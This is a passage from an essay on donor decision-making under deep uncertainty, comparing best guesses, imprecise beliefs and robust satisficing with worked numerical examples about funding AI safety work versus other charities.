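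All three figures are above 0.1, so the method doesn't affect the choice, which supports using a best guess. But the method can affect the choice when the work might do harm. If the work's effect ranges from removing 10% of the risk to adding 10%, the midpoint is zero, and a small change in how the donor weighs the considerations determines whether the work looks good or bad. Success at predicting elections is weak evidence that anyone can make that judgement about events centuries away.

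A donor who refuses to rank two charities by their total effects can still choose between permitted options on other moral grounds, such as a duty to help people who are suffering now or to stop a continuing wrong. This avoids inventing a number, but it gives up the original aim of choosing whatever does the most good overall. It also tends to favour bed nets over work against extinction, because the main justification for that work is its long-term effects.

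Critics take the verdict on Make-A-Wish as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs, since such beliefs would permit almost any donation. The reply is that how much we know about the distant future can't depend on whether we like the practical results. That seems right about the beliefs, but it doesn't defend maximality, which is a rule for choosing. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether maximality is the most plausible rule here, and explores whether a credal set can justify one act more than another when its distributions don't all agree. Grading acts this way again requires some way of weighing the distributions.

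### Good enough in as many cases as possible

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing as an alternative to searching for the best act. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Suppose the donor considers an expected outcome of −20 good enough, and safety work removes only 1% of the risk. With the safety work, the outcome is good enough for any c up to 0.0202. With the alternative that adds 0.1, it is good enough only up to 0.0201, so the donor funds the safety work. If the donor sets the standard at −5 instead, the limits are 0.00505 and 0.0051, so the alternative is more robust and the donor funds that. In general, the donor funds the alternative if the standard is higher than −9.9 and the safety work if it is lower.

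In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise two problems with using this rule for long-term policy. First, to say that one option succeeds in more circumstances than another, the analyst has to measure the sizes of sets of circumstances. Giving equal weight to equal stretches of a range looks much like assigning them equal probabilities, which the analyst was assumed to be unable to do. Second, they ask why a donor should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best option under a rule that also rewards robustness.

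The method may be more useful for designing options than for making the final choice. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes planners who test flood walls against many possible futures, use the failures to think of new designs, and test again. A donor could test safety projects the same way and, if one fails mainly in futures where its research also makes AI more powerful, look for another that limits this side effect. If the work were sure to remove at least 1% of the risk, the maxmin choice over outcomes in the first example would change, even if the donor learned nothing more about c.
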